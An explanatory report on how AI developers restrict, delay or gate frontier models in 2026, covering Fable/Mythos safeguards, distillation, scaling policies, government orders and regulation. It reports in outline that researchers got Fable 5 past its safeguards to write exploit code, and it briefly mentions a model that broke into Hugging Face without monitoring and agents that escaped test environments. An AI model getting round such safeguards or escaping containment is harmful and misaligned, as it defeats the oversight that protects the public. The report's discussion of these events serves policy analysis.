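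Benchmarks provide another measure, because Anthropic sometimes reports scores for both versions. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 60.9%. The safeguards therefore lowered Fable's score by about 8% relative to Mythos's. In November, the two 5.2 versions scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific computing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes this gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

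The loss is much greater in the blocked subjects. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests without a fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on its tests of offensive hacking. An ordinary programmer who pays for Fable gets nearly all of the model's ability, while a virologist mostly gets answers from Opus.

### The restriction on AI research

The 319-page system card released with Fable 5 on 9 June said that Anthropic would make the model less effective at frontier model development, a restriction the launch announcement left out. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which gave as examples the design of AI chips, the systems that prepare data and run pre-training, and the software that spreads training across many machines.

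Unlike the other safeguards, this one was hidden from users. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would weaken the answer. The methods Anthropic mentioned included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it worked, and retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Researchers and developers protested on social media within hours of the launch, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The system card it reissued on 11 June describes a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic says the fallback makes this safeguard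 the same kind as the others.

Anthropic's safety reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build powerful AI systems as risky as Anthropic's, but with weaker safeguards. It had raised this concern in a February risk report but was unsure how serious the danger was. Its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models did little to stop those most willing to break it.

Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard had let it release the model sooner. Users who can see when a safeguard triggers can test its limits, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces this explanation, along with the company's admission that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

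Anthropic also had an obvious competitive reason for the policy, since its staff could use the model to build a successor while customers could not use it to build a rival. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that this was the opposite of the safe path, because the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

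Lambert, who builds open models, made a narrower complaint in the Interconnects essay. He found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and thought Anthropic was entitled to impose them. He could not accept a tool that got worse at his work without notice. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, which is roughly what it then did.

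Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that the model would turn stupid whenever research on Alzheimer's disease involved AI. He was exaggerating, since the restriction was aimed at frontier language models and Anthropic said it should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But users had no way to check, so anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it, even if the true rate was 3 in 10,000.

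Safety and competition are both reasons for the same restriction, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The February report suggests that the safety concern was more than an excuse invented for the launch. But Anthropic's terms exclude even competitors who are careful about safety. The company has also set up access programmes for vetted security teams and life scientists, but in describing them it mentions nothing similar for vetted AI developers.

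The reversal is weak evidence that customers can force a company to sell its model's research ability. Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not remove it, as Willison would have preferred. The visible version may block more harmless work, since Anthropic warned of additional false positives while it refined the classifiers. It is also unclear whether customers were responsible for the change. Many of the best-known critics were researchers and policy experts, and a restriction on 0.03% of traffic can't have cost much in sales. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had good reason to protect its reputation.

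Paying customers had a clearer effect on data retention. At launch, Anthropic insisted on keeping all Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Customers objected to this safeguard, and Anthropic redesigned it so that they would buy the model. The new system, announced in September and developed with more than 100 customers, stores the data on cloud machines the customer controls. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 without any retention.

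### How Anthropic partly reopened biology

Biology is a better test of commercial pressure than frontier AI development, because Anthropic wanted to sell to the people it was blocking. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster, and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates for drug design. Yet Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described both the drug discovery claims and the backlash over rerouted questions.

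Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company began with such a broad block. Useful and dangerous biology can look very similar. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom, and people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic could have waited until its classifiers were better at telling the difference, but this would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

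Even an accurate classifier blocks many harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose customers send a million biology questions and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would block 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company cut the false alarms by 85%, the classifier would still block about 1,500 harmless questions, or about 15 for every dangerous one.

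In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train the biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology benefited most, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered up to $50,000 in credits per project but limited biologists and chemists to Opus models.

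Professional researchers got access by a different route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic worked on with the US government. The programme gives vetted researchers a Mythos model with safeguards suited to their work and leaves its other safeguards in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by the time it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, which only a set of US organisations could use then. By November it had expanded the programme, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

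Demand therefore seems to have helped reopen biology, but only partly for ordinary customers. Five months after the launch, unvetted researchers still could not use Anthropic's best public model for most research biology. Anthropic had already promised narrower classifiers and an access programme on launch day, so demand may have affected how quickly it acted more than what it did.

Cybersecurity followed a similar course. From September, ordinary customers could use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, but not to write the code that exploits them. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene around 60% less often per Claude Code session.

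### What Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 allow

The versions on sale since 9 November are divided in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference between the two is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

| Kind of work | Fable 5.2, for any customer | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|
| General coding, finance, physics | Full model | Full model |
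| Research biology | Most requests go to Opus 5 | Available to approved life scientists |
| Cybersecurity | Many requests go to Opus 4.8 | Available to approved security teams |
| Machine-learning experiments | Anthropic advertises this use | Same model |
| Building frontier AI models | Restricted since June, current status unclear | No announced access programme |

The last row is uncertain because Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention the restriction on frontier development. Anthropic may have kept, changed or dropped that restriction.

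False alarms have continued to fall. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt. This figure can't be combined with the 85% figure from August, which covered only biology.

Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic charges vetted organisations nothing extra for the abilities it withholds from everyone else. If it were withholding them mainly to make money, Mythos would probably cost more. The equal price supports the safety explanation for biology and cybersecurity, but it is not evidence either way for AI development, because Anthropic doesn't sell a version with fewer restrictions in that area.

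### Distillation

To distil a model, a rival sends it a large number of tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the method can be very cheap. At Fable 5.2's price, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. That figure excludes the cost of sending the tasks and training the copy.

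Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. It considers distillation a safety risk because distillers can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It also has a commercial interest in stopping them.

Distillation makes it harder to sell a model without its research ability. When Fable sends a biology question to Opus, a distiller gets only the weaker model's answer, so the classifiers also make it harder to copy Fable's ability in the blocked subjects. They don't protect its general programming skill unless they recognise the requests as distillation. A rival that copies this skill can use its own model for AI research, where Anthropic's classifiers can't block requests.

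Anthropic uses other measures besides classifiers to prevent distillation. With Fable 5.1, it limited how new API accounts can alter earlier parts of a conversation, which blocked one known method of extracting the model's reasoning. It expects a similar limit on future models to disrupt software for a small number of customers. Lambert suspects that complete protection against distillation would make the models much less intelligent or hurt the companies' business in other ways. He calls this a hypothesis and complains that the companies have published too little for outsiders to test it.

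### Selling a weaker model

A company can also keep its strongest model in-house and sell a weaker one with different weights. Anthropic already sells weaker models alongside Fable. When it released Opus 5 in July, it said the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, scores 45.5% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The gap is much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus 5.5 scores 58.7% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%.

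If Anthropic had released only Opus 5.5, most programmers would have lost little, since Anthropic recommends that customers start with that model for everyday coding and office work. Distillers would have had only the weaker model to copy, and Anthropic would not have needed a classifier to decide which requests should go to the stronger one. But scientists would have lost a great deal, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scores 68.1% on the science test, would have been the better product for them.

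A company can also combine two models. According to Deutscher, customers can have Opus 5.5 do most of a job and ask Fable 5.2 for advice when it gets stuck. This saves money, and a company that wanted to ration its best model could use the same design to sell small amounts of that model's help without offering the model directly.

Selling only weaker models keeps an ability off the market for a while, but those models improve too. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% on Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations in September, scores 79.1%. Anthropic now has to restrict, in its second-best models, an ability that only its best model had a few months ago.

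### Whether research can be separated from coding

How much a restriction protects a company's lead depends on how much of the benefit it denies to rivals. The earlier calculation weighed the monthly profit from selling, *m*, against the rival's gain in research speed, *s* − *r*, times the value of a month's lead, *V*. If restrictions on the public version remove a share *b* of the rival's gain, keeping the model in-house pays only when

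(1 − *b*) × (*s* − *r*) × *V* > *m*.

With the earlier figures of $2 billion for *V* and $0.8 billion for *m*, the threshold for keeping the model in-house is a speed difference of 0.4 without restrictions. It rises to 0.53 if the restrictions remove a quarter of the rival's gain, and to 0.8 if they remove half. If they removed 90%, the threshold would be 4, far above any speed difference yet measured, so a company would almost always do better to sell.

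Even a poor filter can be worth having. If the newest model earns $2 billion a month and the filter affects 0.03% of traffic, the company loses perhaps $600,000 a month. If the model would raise a rival's speed from 1.5 to 1.7 and the filter removes only 1% of that gain, the filter would still protect a lead worth $4 million a month. These figures leave out the damage to the company's reputation, which in June was probably greater than the lost revenue.

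For Fable, *b* is probably low. Anthropic aimed the restriction at a few specialised kinds of work, but much of what speeds up AI research is also useful in other fields. Mythos 5.1 wrote custom code for graphics chips that made seven biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast. Biologists wanted the speedup because they run such models thousands of times, but an AI company needs the same skill to make its own models cheaper to train and run.

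Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research. The model can run ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes, and then keep making changes that improve the result. A bank might use it to improve a fraud detector, and an AI company might use it to improve a language model. Both projects involve the same skill, so a classifier has to distinguish them by their purpose, and many individual requests contain little information about that.

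A broader block would further reduce what a rival gains from the model, but it would soon affect the coding tools that customers pay for. Blocking particular companies would affect fewer customers, but it is hard to enforce, as xAI's use of Claude through Cursor shows.

Some research skills, such as choosing the design of a frontier model or deciding how to spend a very large training budget, have few uses outside a handful of companies, so a developer could more easily block them in a public model. Blocking them would achieve little at present, because researchers use agents mostly for coding and monitoring, and much less for deciding what to try. If models become good at those decisions, blocking that help could remove a larger share of what rivals gain from the model, with little effect on ordinary programmers.

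## Whether company policies and governments can delay a release

A company's own safety policy or a government can delay or interrupt the sale of a model, and both did in 2026. OpenAI's safety rules slowed the release of Astra in August, and in June the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Anthropic had already dropped its best-known promise to pause, partly because its competitors had not made the same promise.

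### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place before going further with a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. The promise applied to releasing models as well as training them.

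The safeguard commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. With the leading companies only months apart, Anthropic could probably have used that clause sooner or later.

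The policy did improve Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it needed to meet its own standard.

Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, the day its staff received an early version of Mythos Preview. It mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that it might be unable to meet the strictest security standards on its own.

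Anthropic's tests were also less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

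In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" among its reasons for weakening a rule that might have delayed a release. The company feared losing influence over safety as well as losing sales.

The rewrite also set a much higher threshold for research-capable models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had contained the risk from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said the possibility was becoming harder to rule out. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps double the pace of AI progress.

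Anthropic revised that threshold again in July. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has found this hard to define. A sceptic might object that the company keeps changing the test as its models get closer to meeting it.

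Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation once Anthropic has a model above the threshold | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
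| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Competitors are close, and some have weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The situation in the last row looks the most likely, given how close the race is. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in that situation. It would need approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust to go ahead if its decision relied heavily on the argument that other companies' models already posed similar risks.

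In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word and now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They still worry that it makes a dangerous release more likely and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought a pause very likely, and they concluded that being honest about this was better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep.

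Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview six weeks after the rewrite, though its policy did not require this, and it paused general releases in November. Its managers' judgement seems to have mattered more than the written promise. Outsiders can't rely on that judgement in the same way, because managers can end a voluntary delay whenever they choose.

### OpenAI's rules and Astra

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The company originally said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI decided it could release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. This made OpenAI's safety rule depend partly on what its competitors do, much as Anthropic's escape clause had done for its own policy.

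Astra was the first test of the rule at the critical level. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

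On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

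This is the clearest known case of a written company policy delaying a release. The delay was probably short, but outsiders can't measure it because OpenAI has not published the original launch date. OpenAI itself decided both that the model was dangerous and that it had dealt with the danger.

OpenAI also slowed its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of any tests involving tool use, for models at least as capable as Sol. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says this monitoring takes "a fifth of the machine", but OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% applies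 only to the inference compute it monitors. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated the model.

OpenAI has since gone further, though much of the detail is not public. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to formalize this practice. By 18 November, it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

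Most of these new requirements apply to training and internal use. They can delay a release by slowing the model's development, but the published requirements set no minimum wait between finishing a model and selling it.

### The government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic released Fable 5 one week after the order.

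The government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday 12 June, effective immediately. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

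The order resulted from findings by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had not accessed any of the hacking ability that distinguished the Mythos class from other models.

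Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the company itself considered the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the government had good reason to worry.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

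Anthropic also made several commitments to the government. It would:

- give officials early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test it and its safeguards before broad release;
- tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards;
- provide staff and compute for joint research;
- work with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

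Anthropic announced these commitments on the day the controls ended. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic did not describe the commitments as conditions for lifting the order, but they seem to have been at least part of what it had to agree to in order to get the model back.

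The episode showed that the US government can stop the sale of a model almost at once without a law written for AI. An order that applied only to foreigners ended all sales because Anthropic sold worldwide and couldn't verify its customers' nationality. A similar order could have less effect on a company that can, since it might keep its American customers.

Anthropic still had the model under the order, and its American employees could presumably have kept using it for research while customers had to use older models. A government that blocks a release to reduce misuse can therefore increase the company's lead over everyone else.

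It is harder to say how much commercial pressure shortened the ban. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that investors would dislike the risk of the government switching off its models at will. This gave Anthropic a reason to settle, but the government decided when to lift the order. The administration had its own reasons to lift it, since it wanted American AI to spread abroad. Anthropic's evidence also suggests that the case against Fable 5 was fairly weak. A model that had clearly helped someone attack a hospital might have stayed off the market much longer.

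Companies have been more careful to involve the government since then. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra. That month, officials briefed some companies on a process for reviewing models before release, but Axios reported that the officials had not decided how long a review would take or who would conduct it.

All these interventions were about hacking. The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to block models on those grounds might also prohibit companies from fully automating AI research. Such a ban would restrict how a company uses a model internally but wouldn't necessarily delay the model's sale.

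### What the law requires before and after release

Most regulation of frontier AI was written as if the danger began when a product reached customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how the main laws treated internal use as of January 2026.

| Law | While the model is internal | On release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents within 15 days | A public transparency report |
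| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register with the state | A public transparency report |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of how the company manages risk; reports of serious incidents | A detailed report on the model |

Both states also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so companies can largely decide whether it refers to how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how important the work is. Companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. If staff retrain a model a little every day, it could be much more capable by the end of a quarter without any single change that seemed big enough to report.

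Regulators have few ways to check what companies tell them. They can learn about a model on sale from users, researchers and journalists, but they can't learn about an internal model this way. The state laws require summaries but not the test results behind them. New York's register lists developers but not their internal models. California has no register, though it protects some employees who report dangers.

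The European rules are broader as written. Kwon and Casper think the rules probably cover most models that a company uses internally for real work, because the Act applies to systems a company puts into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. No court had tested this reading.

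Maheshwari and colleagues, writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, confirm that all three sets of rules call for reports on internal use. The EU's powers have since grown. The Next Web reported that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from test environments. Some lawyers think the research exemption covers such testing, so these cases may settle how far the Act applies to internal use.

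Lighter duties for internal models give a company a reason to postpone a release, but the reason is weak in California and New York. Waiting mainly lets a company avoid publishing a report, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long reports with their major models. In the earlier worked example, a month's delay lost the company $0.8 billion, far more than any report costs to write.

European rules could have more effect. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. But a company worried about such a fine could release a model elsewhere first, so the rules are more likely to delay its release in Europe than worldwide.

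A federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied would create a stronger incentive to keep models internal. It would forbid companies that break its rules from releasing a model, but would define release as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that never released a model could ignore the bill's rules for years without facing that penalty. A June draft of another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override local laws on AI development but preserve those on deployment. Depending on how Congress defined development and deployment, it could remove state rules on internal use and leave the rules on release in place.

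### Why companies want to wait together

A company that delays alone loses customers to rivals that don't. Suppose two equal companies each have a new model ready, and earn these amounts per month, in billions of dollars:

| | B releases | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | A earns 1.0, B earns 1.0 | A earns 1.6, B earns 0.2 |
| **A waits** | A earns 0.2, B earns 1.6 | Both earn 0.6 from older models |

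Waiting costs A $0.8 billion a month if B releases, but $0.4 billion if both wait. An agreement to wait therefore halves the cost, but both companies would still have to value the extra safety at more than $0.4 billion a month for it to be worthwhile. Each could also gain $1 billion a month by breaking the agreement while the other kept to it, which is why proposals for a joint slowdown usually depend on some way to verify compliance.

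Anthropic made this argument in a June essay that the Center for AI Safety describes. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but said any slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide so that the least cautious developers did not catch up. OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, uses similar reasoning. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and says its own summer pause hurt it competitively.

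OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards its proposed limits on AI capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not set the first threshold or specify how a company would show that it was ready to pass it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

These proposals would mainly slow the building of stronger models, and a company could follow them while selling each finished model as soon as it liked. Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would also allow immediate sale, because it restricts a new model's use in research. Slower development would still help customers keep up with the company's staff. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, a lag of three and a half months would leave staff ahead by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Patel's proposal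 would even encourage early release, because its 90-day wait would start only once the public had the model.

An agreement among competitors to delay sales would also face a legal problem, because jointly withholding a product leaves customers with less choice, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

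Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawsuit doesn't stop any company from delaying a model on its own. If it affects release dates, it probably makes companies more reluctant to agree on a delay.

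The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these terms sets a waiting period or gives an auditor the power to block a release, though a company might find it awkward to launch a model soon after its auditor criticised its safeguards.
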